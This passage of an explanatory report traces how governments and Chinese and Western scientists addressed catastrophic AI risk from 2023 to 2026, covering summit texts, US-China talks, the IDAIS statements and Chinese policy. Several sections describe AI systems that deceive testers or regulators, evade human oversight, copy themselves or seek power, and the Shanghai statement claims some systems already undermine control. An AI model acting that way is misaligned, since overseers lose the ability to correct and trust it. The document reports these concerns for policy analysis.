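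Russia is not on the list of countries represented at Bletchley. The list shows only who attended, so Russia may have been invited and stayed away. It is much more likely that Britain did not invite Russia, since Britain was arming Ukraine at the time and Ukraine took part. Either way, Russia's absence is not evidence of how its government saw the danger.

### Seoul: a more exact text without China

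South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced three documents, and China joined none of them.

China did not sign the first two texts, the Seoul Declaration and its annex, because national leaders agreed them on the first day, in a session to which the hosts had not invited China. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union as signatories. The annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), lists exactly the members of the group that had discussed testing at Bletchley.

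The third document is more revealing because China took part in the ministers' sessions. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists nineteen governments among the main participants in those sessions, and all of them except China adopted the ministerial statement. In all, 27 countries and the European Union adopted it. Brazil and Ireland, which had backed the Bletchley Declaration, are also not among the signers.

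The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) refers to "severe risks" rather than "catastrophic" ones, but it gives specific examples. One is a model that could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons. Another is a model with the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", whether by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. No other text that governments agreed in these months comes as close to describing how people might lose control of AI. The ministers also planned to work out thresholds at which risks would count as severe unless developers took precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in France.

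China may have refused to join the statement because it objected to the arrangement, not to the worry behind it. The statement gives a central role to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, and the countries building them had just agreed to work as a network. China had no such institute and no place in the network, which must have looked much like the "exclusive clubs" that Zhang had complained about. The statement also offered China less in return, because ministers who had agreed on broad concern at Bletchley were now starting to define what a dangerous model was. The passage on human oversight was not necessarily an obstacle, since Zhang had asked for something similar in New York. But this explanation is an inference, and a government that found the worry exaggerated would also be expected to refuse.

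Sixteen AI developers made voluntary safety commitments in Seoul, including one Chinese company, the Beijing start-up Zhipu AI. China Daily noted that the developers came from the United States, the Middle East, Europe and China.

### Geneva: two delegations with different aims

The United States and China had meanwhile begun their own talks. Two weeks after Bletchley, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit.

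The meeting went badly, by most American accounts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, reports that the American side brought technical experts to go through the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Four people who attended said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to the controls.

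The contrast between experts and diplomats is slightly overstated, because at least some of the Chinese delegation probably knew the subject. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists China's science ministry, industry ministry, economic planning agency and internet regulator among the participants, along with its foreign ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The two governments' public statements do fit the American account of who set the agenda. In PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, Watson says that the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese foreign ministry says it took a "stern stance" on American restrictions. Chinese state media described the tone more positively. The headline of Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional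 and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) repeats the official description of the talks, though a line beneath it blames American "hegemony" for undermining joint efforts.

Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* reports that, before the meeting, a US official said the aim was to exchange views on technical risks and that nobody should expect a major deal.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, has offered two explanations for the Chinese attitude. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials were not as "AGI-pilled" as Americans. They saw AI as something to spread through factories and services, so misalignment and loss of control seemed abstract to them. If that is right, the Chinese government did not share the concern in 2024. But Sullivan also said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". If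 so, Chinese officials might have been quite worried about the risks and still refused to discuss them with the country that was withholding chips from them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it claimed.

All of this testimony comes from one side, much of it from people who had hoped for more. It is fairly good evidence that the Chinese delegation put chips first, but weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders believed. Sullivan had the impression that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, accepted the need to cooperate on the technology but felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

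### Lima: one sentence about nuclear weapons

Six months after Geneva, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and both affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never made that statement before, according to KNPR (2024), a US public radio station.

The Lima agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes it much more broadly, as a deal to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which includes the sensors that detect a launch, the software that interprets the signals and the networks that carry orders. A president who decides within minutes, based on a warning from an AI system, would still comply with the agreement.

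In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He was concerned that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything". He said they had to start somewhere, and that the agreement was a straightforward proposition.

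That largely explains why such a narrow point could succeed. Neither leader wanted to hand the decision to launch to a machine, so neither conceded anything by saying so. The sentence put no limit on chips, models or research, and it required no inspections. It also didn't limit the number of warheads, which Sullivan distinguished as a matter for arms control. Nobody had to agree on whether superintelligence was possible, since even a general who has never thought about runaway AI can see the case against an automatic launch.

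Even so, Sullivan (2026) recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He writes that Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so an agreement with the United States would put some distance between China and Russia.

Two months earlier, in September 2024, China had turned down a text with the same idea. This was a non-binding declaration backed by most of the governments at a separate summit on military AI in Seoul. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that the declaration said people, not AI, should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) explains that it also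 dealt with international law, human oversight and risk assessment across military AI. A government that disliked any of this had reason not to sign. India and Israel attended and didn't sign either. The hosts had excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. When a reporter in Lima asked whether Beijing had changed its position, Sullivan replied only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and now there was one.

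Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that governments may find it easier to agree where AI meets nuclear weapons than elsewhere in either field. The Lima sentence is limited evidence of shared concern about AI, though. It shows that Washington and Beijing both feared a nuclear war that no human had chosen, but they had both feared nuclear war for sixty years, for reasons unrelated to AI.

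### Paris: from safety to opportunity

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks with China but found it uninterested. The administration's attitude became public at the third summit, which France and India chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

France had already shifted the focus away from safety before its summit. It chose the name AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. In 2024 French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics, and CSIS expected investment, talent and infrastructure to get more attention. About sixty signatories, including China, India, the European Union and the African Union's executive, but not Russia, endorsed the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

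The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. Even a mild text about inclusion, sustainability and international governance offered little to a government with that view. The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but found it too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. Days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a sign that it now cared more about misuse by criminals and hostile states than about a broader range of harms.

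The joint statement from Paris left out most of what the earlier summits had included. Its signers praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and repeated that AI should be safe and trustworthy. Their priorities were wider access, open markets, jobs and energy use, and they promised to keep working on the danger to the integrity of information. They did not mention catastrophic harm, biological weapons, AI that escapes oversight, or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

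The Paris statement left out loss of control, although governments had more information about it than in 2023. At Bletchley they had commissioned an international panel of experts to review the science, and the panel's first full report, published less than two weeks before the Paris summit, discussed loss of control at length. The omission doesn't prove that governments had stopped worrying, since the hosts had set out to write about something else. China's signature is even weaker evidence, because China had been asking for a text about fair access to AI since Zhang's speech in 2023 and could sign this one without taking any position on whether AI might escape human control. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, kept to the Paris theme.

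## October 2023 to 2026: joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

A group of Chinese and Western scientists kept signing statements about catastrophic risk while governments were dropping the subject from their summit texts. The scientists met five times between October 2023 and April 2026, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their statements are far longer than the one-sentence extinction statement, so they show more clearly what the signers fear and want done.

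### How the dialogues work

Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The Safe AI Forum, a small organisation founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, runs the series. It takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from FAR.AI, the non-profit that first housed the forum. Each meeting also has partners, which have included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

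The participants are mostly senior computer scientists, with some specialists in law and policy, a few retired politicians and diplomats, and some people from AI companies. They talk for two to four days, write a statement, and publish it in English and Chinese. In Beijing and Shanghai, they then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads.

Participants in the meetings do not have to sign the statements. More than twenty experts came to the first meeting and only some of them signed, according to Tsinghua AIR, the AI institute that Zhang founded at Tsinghua University. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the meeting his laboratory co-hosted but is not on IDAIS's published list of signers. Geoffrey Hinton signed the Beijing statement in 2024 but presumably took part remotely, since Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) suggests that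 he first visited China in July 2025.

In these statements, "consensus" therefore means agreement among people who accepted an invitation to discuss extreme risks. No prominent sceptic such as Yann LeCun or Michael I. Jordan has signed one. Not all signers are leading scientists. Of the 32 in Shanghai, three worked for the Safe AI Forum and one was a doctoral student.

In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the IDAIS series to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. Gardels credits those conferences with helping to bring about several arms control treaties. Pugwash depended on Soviet scientists, but nobody with a post in Russia signed any of the first four IDAIS statements.

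### Oxford: an existential risk

The first meeting took place from 18 to 20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The group published its statement on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces the text and lists nineteen signers. Four of them had posts in China: Yao, Zhang, Yi Zeng and HongJiang Zhang, who chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

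The signers warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems might "escape human control altogether". They thought that even systems that work as intended could weaken existing institutions. Taking these dangers together, they said AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". Existential risk usually covers extinction and any other disaster from which humanity could never recover, so the term is slightly broader than the wording of the extinction statement. It is still much stronger than "catastrophic" harm, the wording governments accepted at Bletchley that week.

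The Chinese version goes further and states that AI *will* pose an existential risk. This may be a loose translation, but it shows that the Chinese signers did not soften the text for readers at home.

The signers wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. The signers also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Russell said that if companies could not show that their systems were safe, "they cannot build or deploy their systems."

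### Beijing: five red lines

The Oxford statement did not define the red lines. The second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, proposed five. According to the text published by IDAIS, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction, or break the treaties on biological and chemical weapons;
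- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines.

The first two lines and the last are about loss of control. Enforcing the others depends on the line on deception, because regulators would rely on tests that a deceptive system could fool. Some of the wording would be hard to apply. For example, a company could dispute whether a system's influence had grown "unduly".

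The signers described the danger as "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Their boldest proposal was to make a country's access to global markets depend on whether its AI rules passed an international audit. The Chinese scientists' endorsement was notable because the United States was already restricting China's access to chips.

Of the 24 signers, 13 were based in China. They included Fu Ying, the former vice minister of foreign affairs; Huang Tiejun, who wrote the 2015 "superbrain" article; and Xue Lan, a specialist in technology policy at Tsinghua. Two worked at large AI developers: Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance.

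The group met Chinese officials on the second day. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the statement. A Financial Times article excerpted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* described their presence as a sign of tacit official endorsement. That is plausible, but officials can praise visiting scientists without agreeing to anything, and the report of their enthusiasm comes from the organisers.

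### Venice: how to check that the lines hold

In September 2024 the group met in Venice and worked on enforcement. It warned in a statement that loss of control or malicious use could lead to "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity", possibly "at any time".

The signers asked developers to prove to their own governments that a system would not cross the red lines. For less capable models, limited testing would be enough. A model that passed an early-warning threshold, a sign that it might be close to crossing a line, would need a safety case. This is a documented argument that a design has a low probability of causing harm. Engineers in other dangerous industries already write them. A government could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

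An international body would bring national safety authorities together and ensure that each country took a minimum set of precautions. The hardest problem was how one government could check what another's companies were doing. The signers proposed research funds that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development. Part of the money would pay to develop verification methods, such as outside audits and mechanisms built into AI chips. These methods might one day let a country check another's reports of its large training runs without seeing its secrets.

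Gardels called the Venice text the group's most substantive consensus so far. He was not a neutral judge, because he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting, but the text was the most detailed up to then. IDAIS lists 31 signers, 11 of them based in China. Some of the new signers came from government, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ong Chen Hui, a serving official at Singapore's media and technology regulator.

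### Shanghai: systems that already resist control

The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, was about deception. The earlier statements had placed loss of control mostly in the future, but this time the signers wrote that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples. Concordia AI regarded this as a sign of greater urgency. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, was one of the signers.

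Their proposals mostly repeated those from Beijing and Venice. Developers would test systems thoroughly before release and monitor them afterwards. Countries would agree on red lines, with compliance that others could verify, and an international body would coordinate the standards. The newer proposal was research into systems that are safe by design, so that developers would not have to add safeguards to a finished model.

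Fifteen of the 32 signers were based in China. Two of them, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute that advises on policy and helps set technical standards. Another was a co-founder of the AI company StepFun. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety also signed.

Chinese government researchers signed the Shanghai statement, so it is better evidence than the Oxford one that people close to the state could publicly endorse a warning about loss of control. It does not show how far such people changed Chinese policy.

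### London: attackers with little skill

The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, produced a very different statement, about the danger that criminals, terrorists or lone individuals would use AI for cyberattacks and to make biological weapons. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the participants drafted and signed the statement during the three days, and all four founders signed it.

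The signers predicted that within a year people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of a state. Such attacks could shut down hospitals, water supplies or air traffic control. AI systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and the signers thought some damage was now likely. They expected biological misuse to develop more slowly, but wrote that in two years the leading systems had gone from well below the level of experts with doctorates to above it on tasks such as planning experiments and solving laboratory problems.

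The London demands are more practical than the earlier ones:

- Governments and developers should agree on levels of hacking ability at which a model needs testing and a delayed release, and should write them into a legal agreement.
- Developers should give defenders early access to the strongest models, and check the identity of other users.
- Companies that make DNA to order should have to screen what their customers request.
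- Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, should remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data.

The last of these would affect Chinese companies in particular, because they release many of the leading open-weight models.

Loss of control appears only once in the London statement, near the end, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead". The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear. The largest loss the signers mention is "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", which the official Chinese translation changes to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Translation errors this large make it seem more likely that the "will" in the Chinese version of the Oxford statement was also a mistake.

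### Had the common ground narrowed?

The change of subject could mean that Chinese and Western scientists had less left to agree on, or just that one danger had become more immediate. There is good evidence for the second explanation. In Transformer's article *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said that AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than the ability to detect and block them. His example was a series of attacks in late 2025 in which hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

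As the signers described it, AI had also come close to or crossed two of the Beijing red lines, which forbade systems that could carry out serious cyberattacks on their own or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. In London the signers wrote, without mentioning the red lines, that some systems could now carry out cyberattacks that once took specialists weeks, and that controlled studies showed a substantial benefit to people planning work with viruses.

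But urgency doesn't fully explain why the London statement is about attackers who do not work for any government. Nine months earlier in Shanghai, the group had described systems that undermine human control as a present problem too, and the hackers in Bengio's example allegedly worked for the Chinese state. Criminals and terrorists are a convenient focus for scientists from rival countries, because neither side has to accuse the other. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and a Chinese arms control association had already taken this approach in February 2026, when their joint statement on biosecurity mentioned misuse by "non-state actors".

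The scientists were probably still worried about loss of control, since all four founders had signed the statement against building superintelligence six months earlier. The London meeting was about AI-enabled attacks from the start, just as the Shanghai meeting had been about deception, so its statement is weak evidence of what the signers thought about other dangers. It does suggest on which issues they expected governments to listen. The statement names the United States and China as having a particular responsibility for coordination, and both governments already had police forces and cybersecurity agencies that could act on the advice.

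### Two broader scientific efforts

Other scientific projects have involved more people and countries but made weaker demands. On 26 April 2025, two months after governments split at the Paris summit, Singapore hosted a conference on AI safety. According to Euronews (2025), its government did not want to wait for the next summit in India. The participants agreed on a list of research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) sorts these into three tasks: measuring a system's risks, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of systems after release. Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang were among the first eight authors.

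This was easy to agree on because a researcher who thinks extinction very unlikely can still want better ways to test and control AI, and because the list did not require any government or company to act. The list shows that Chinese and Western experts regard control as a serious research problem, but gives little idea of how worried they are.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has more political standing. Bengio chairs it, and its advisory panel includes experts nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Yi Zeng was China's nominee and Balaraman Ravindran was India's. Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda each had a nominee too.

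Russia had no nominee on the panel. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat and Ukraine has a nominee, so Russia was probably not invited, as at Bletchley. The list of contributors also includes no US government nominee, although Russell and other Americans advised as individuals. South Africa, Argentina, Pakistan and Iran had no nominees either. The report did have advisers from China, India and Kenya.

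According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the safety report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, and counts loss of control as a malfunction. Its senior advisers included Hinton and Yao, but also Arvind Narayanan, who thinks the extinction story is mistaken. An IDAIS statement can be blunter because everyone who signs already agrees. Because the safety report's advisers do not all agree, it has to record disagreement about extreme scenarios, but it is also better evidence of what experts from different countries jointly accept. They accept that loss of control is worth studying, but not that it is likely.

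### The red lines call and its deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* was addressed to governments and open to a much wider range of signers. More than 200 prominent people had signed when it appeared in September 2025, and the total later passed 300. Unusually, Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, signed as a company. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance also signed as institutions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign as companies, though OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and dozens of employees of the three companies signed as individuals.

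By early December 2026, weeks before the call's deadline, governments had not reached the agreement it asked for. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* had predicted at the launch that American opposition would prevent much progress.

The organisers' plan was more modest than the headline demand implied, because even if it had succeeded, 2026 would have ended with the start of treaty talks. They hoped that governments would endorse some first red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and that the UN dialogue in Geneva in July would then produce a list. By the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly or a group of willing governments would call for negotiations on a treaty. The New Delhi summit covered other subjects. All 193 UN member states met in Geneva, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026)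 reports, but they did not agree on red lines.

The campaign's own account of its progress, on the website of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, is more cheerful. It held six workshops in five countries and spoke to diplomats from more than twenty. The same six subjects came up each time:

- weapons of mass destruction
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- the safety of children

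This is some evidence of agreement about which subjects matter, though not about where to draw the lines. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (The Future Society, 2026), the organisers' report on one of the workshops, says that participants did not fully agree on the specific proposals.

The campaign also counts US Vice President JD Vance among the leaders who have supported binding international guardrails. That is hard to reconcile with his Paris speech against excessive regulation.

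### The statement against superintelligence

The October 2025 statement goes much further than the red lines call, since it proposes prohibiting the development of superintelligence, at least for now. It mentions extinction only in the introduction, at the end of a list that also includes economic decline and lost freedoms. A person could therefore support the ban because they fear unemployment or powerful companies.

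The *Statement on Superintelligence* had almost 65,000 signatures within weeks and 71,390 by July 2026, when growth had nearly stopped, according to the Future of Life Institute. About 5,000 of these came from a separate petition. The total isn't broken down by country, so it doesn't show how much support the ban it calls for has outside the West.

Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang among the Chinese signers. The Future of Life Institute also mentions an AI executive called Peng Zhang, probably the head of Zhipu AI who signed the Beijing statement. If so, the head of one of China's leading AI developers has endorsed a ban on technology that his industry may be heading towards.

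### Signers by region

The table assigns people to countries by the posts they listed, and former leaders by the country they governed. The figures for the red lines call come from the website's main page and the "initial signatories" in Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*. They exclude a longer list of later signers, which includes many students and members of the public.

| Region | First four IDAIS statements | Red lines call | Countries with a nominee on the safety report's panel |
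|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 25 | 9 | 1 |
| Russia | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| India | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Africa | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Latin America | 0 | at least 5 | 3 |
| All signers or countries | 58 | about 290 | 29 |

People based in China make up 43% of those who signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements, but only about 3% of the prominent signers of the red lines call. Even the 3% is more than double their share of the extinction statement's signers. The difference between 43% and 3% is due to how the statements were organised, not to opinion in China. IDAIS exists to bring Chinese and Western scientists together, while two organisations with roots in France and the United States run the red lines campaign.

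The African signers of the red lines call were mostly officials, lawyers and campaigners, and half of them were Nigerian. The Latin American signers included two former presidents, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Francisco Sagasti of Peru. Few in either group were AI researchers, so their signatures show that the call had support outside the field, but not that African or Latin American computer scientists share the fears of those in Beijing and Montreal.

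### Do the same few people sign everything?

Largely the same people in China have signed these statements. Of the nine people in China who signed the red lines call early, eight had already signed either the extinction statement or an IDAIS statement. The ninth, Liang Zheng, is vice dean of a Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan directs.

The same names appear in other joint texts. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024), Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan joined Bengio, Hinton and colleagues in warning of an irreversible loss of control. Yao, Yi Zeng and Brian Tse signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, about the dangers of combining AI with biology. Zeng also signed a declaration published by The Elders, a group of former world leaders.

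| Signer | Extinction statement | IDAIS, 2023 to 2025 | Red lines call | Other joint texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Yes | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | Yes | Superintelligence statement, Singapore Consensus, Science article |
| Andrew Yao | No | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | Yes | Superintelligence statement, Science article, biosecurity statement |
| Yi Zeng | Yes | Oxford, Beijing, Venice | Yes | Pause letter, biosecurity statement, Elders declaration |
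| Xue Lan | No | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | Yes | Singapore Consensus, Science article |
| Brian Tse | Yes | Shanghai | Yes | Biosecurity statement |
| Huang Tiejun | No | Beijing | Yes | Pause letter |
| Tang Jie, founder of Z.ai | No | Venice | Yes | |
| Xianyuan Zhan | Yes | None | Yes | |

The two published lists for Venice differ over Ya-Qin Zhang. FAR.AI's includes him, while the one from IDAIS does not.

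Ten statements with overlapping signers are therefore much weaker evidence than ten statements from independent groups would be. The Western signers overlap too, and Bengio, Hinton and Russell have signed nearly all of them. But many other Western researchers are alarmed, and it is harder to show that many others in China are. Some of the newer Chinese signers are also junior colleagues of the earlier ones. It can be awkward to refuse to sign a statement that one's dean has signed, and two of the Shanghai signers worked at institutes that Yao heads.

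The number of signatories based in China has grown, though. Four signed in Oxford, followed by nine new signatories in Beijing, four in Venice and eight in Shanghai. Of these 25 people, 14 have signed only one of the four statements. The newcomers included company executives, researchers from a state-affiliated institute and more professors from Tsinghua.

Defenders of the dialogues can also answer that who signs matters more than how many people sign. Yao is China's only Turing Award winner, Zhang used to run Baidu, and Fu Ying was a vice minister. They can get a meeting with a minister, which even a large group of unknown lecturers could not. They also have reputations to lose, so their willingness to sign repeatedly suggests that they mean it and that the authorities don't object.

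That is a good reason to take the statements seriously as a channel to the Chinese government, but it doesn't make the signers representative of Chinese researchers. Being senior at a university also doesn't give them control over what companies build. People from Zhipu AI, ByteDance and StepFun have signed IDAIS statements, but nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent signed any of the first four.

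## 2023 to 2026: how far the concern entered Chinese policy

Several Chinese scientists who sign joint statements also advise their government. Since 2024 some of their fears have appeared in official Chinese documents, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping spoke publicly about preventing "loss of control" of AI. Hardly any of this binds companies, and specialists disagree about whether China's leaders share the fear or just find it useful.

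### Who advises whom

According to Singer and colleagues, professors are one of the main channels through which technical ideas reach senior Chinese officials, and the best-connected professors on AI work at Tsinghua University. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Andrew Yao, whose undergraduate programme supplies graduates to some of the country's leading AI start-ups, has received a public letter of praise from Xi. Fu Ying runs a Tsinghua centre that has discussed AI and national security with American think tanks for years. Outside Tsinghua, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences directs a Beijing institute that appears to test Chinese models for safety.

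In 2021, before the extinction statement, a committee that Xue chaired for the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The compulsory rules of those years dealt with other matters: recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. The 2023 rules required companies that offer generative AI to assess their models, mainly to stop them from producing politically sensitive content.

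The extinction statement and the Bletchley summit then helped make runaway AI a respectable subject in Beijing. At the summit, Britain and the United States both announced government AI safety institutes, which gave Chinese advisers something specific to ask for. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute.

A month later the Communist Party's leaders included "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system" among their goals for the next five years. They listed it with public safety problems such as pandemics, roughly as the extinction statement had called for. But the official explanation of the goal mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms. The connection to the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models" came from an official from Jiangsu province, writing in the *People's Daily*.

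Singer and colleagues based this history partly on interviews, and people who lobby for a policy tend to remember their lobbying as successful. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, offers a different explanation in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Lu writes that officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind. They take it more seriously now that those models are close to the best American ones, partly because China can't credibly lead on AI without addressing other countries' worries. Both explanations may be right, since officials have more reason to listen to a warning when the dangerous model could be Chinese.

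### CnAISDA, an institute without inspectors

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. It debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris summit. Over the preceding months, competing groups in Beijing and Shanghai had set up bodies that might have become the national institute.

The government did not have to choose between existing organisations, because CnAISDA is a network of them. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Yao, Xue and Zeng are among its leaders, according to MIRI. One member, an industrial development centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, is a surprising choice because it has little background in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest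 that it may handle administration or represent industry.

CnAISDA represents China in international discussions and advises the government. It does not test models itself, though some of its members do. In June 2025 it seemed to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA's phone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Nothing suggests that it can make a company submit a model for testing or postpone a release. Fu Ying wrote that it had government support but did not clarify its relationship with the government.

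Its founders went further in the document they presented in Paris, where they called for scientists and governments to set thresholds that would give early warning of "catastrophic or existential risks" from AI. Governments had avoided the word "existential" at Bletchley, and when France and India announced their own institutes in January 2025, neither country mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control.

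The association's English name puts "safety" before "development" and its Chinese name reverses the order, which suggests that its founders had two audiences in mind. But the Chinese version of the founding document also mentions existential risk, so they did not hide it from Chinese readers.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

English-speaking researchers usually distinguish AI safety, which includes preventing accidents and loss of control, from AI security, which means protection against attackers. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. It is the same word used in "national security" and "political security", so officials also use it when they write about censorship and social stability.

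The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and both translations appear on the cover of the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework is a guide to AI risks from TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. The framework's English title translates *anquan* as "safety", while in the committee's name the word is part of the term translated as "Cybersecurity".

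In the framework's chapter on what its English contents page calls "inherent safety risks", the committee lists models that deceive their testers or refuse a user's instructions. It also lists countries that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, and models that attackers trick into producing illegal information, which in China includes forbidden political speech.

Readers have to check which risk each passage of China's "AI safety framework" describes, because the name alone is misleading. It will probably suggest a text about deceptive models, though readers who know how China censors the internet may assume that the whole framework is about political control, and neither reading is correct. The Party's 2024 goal is ambiguous in the same way, because it could equally well be translated as a system for supervising AI *security*.

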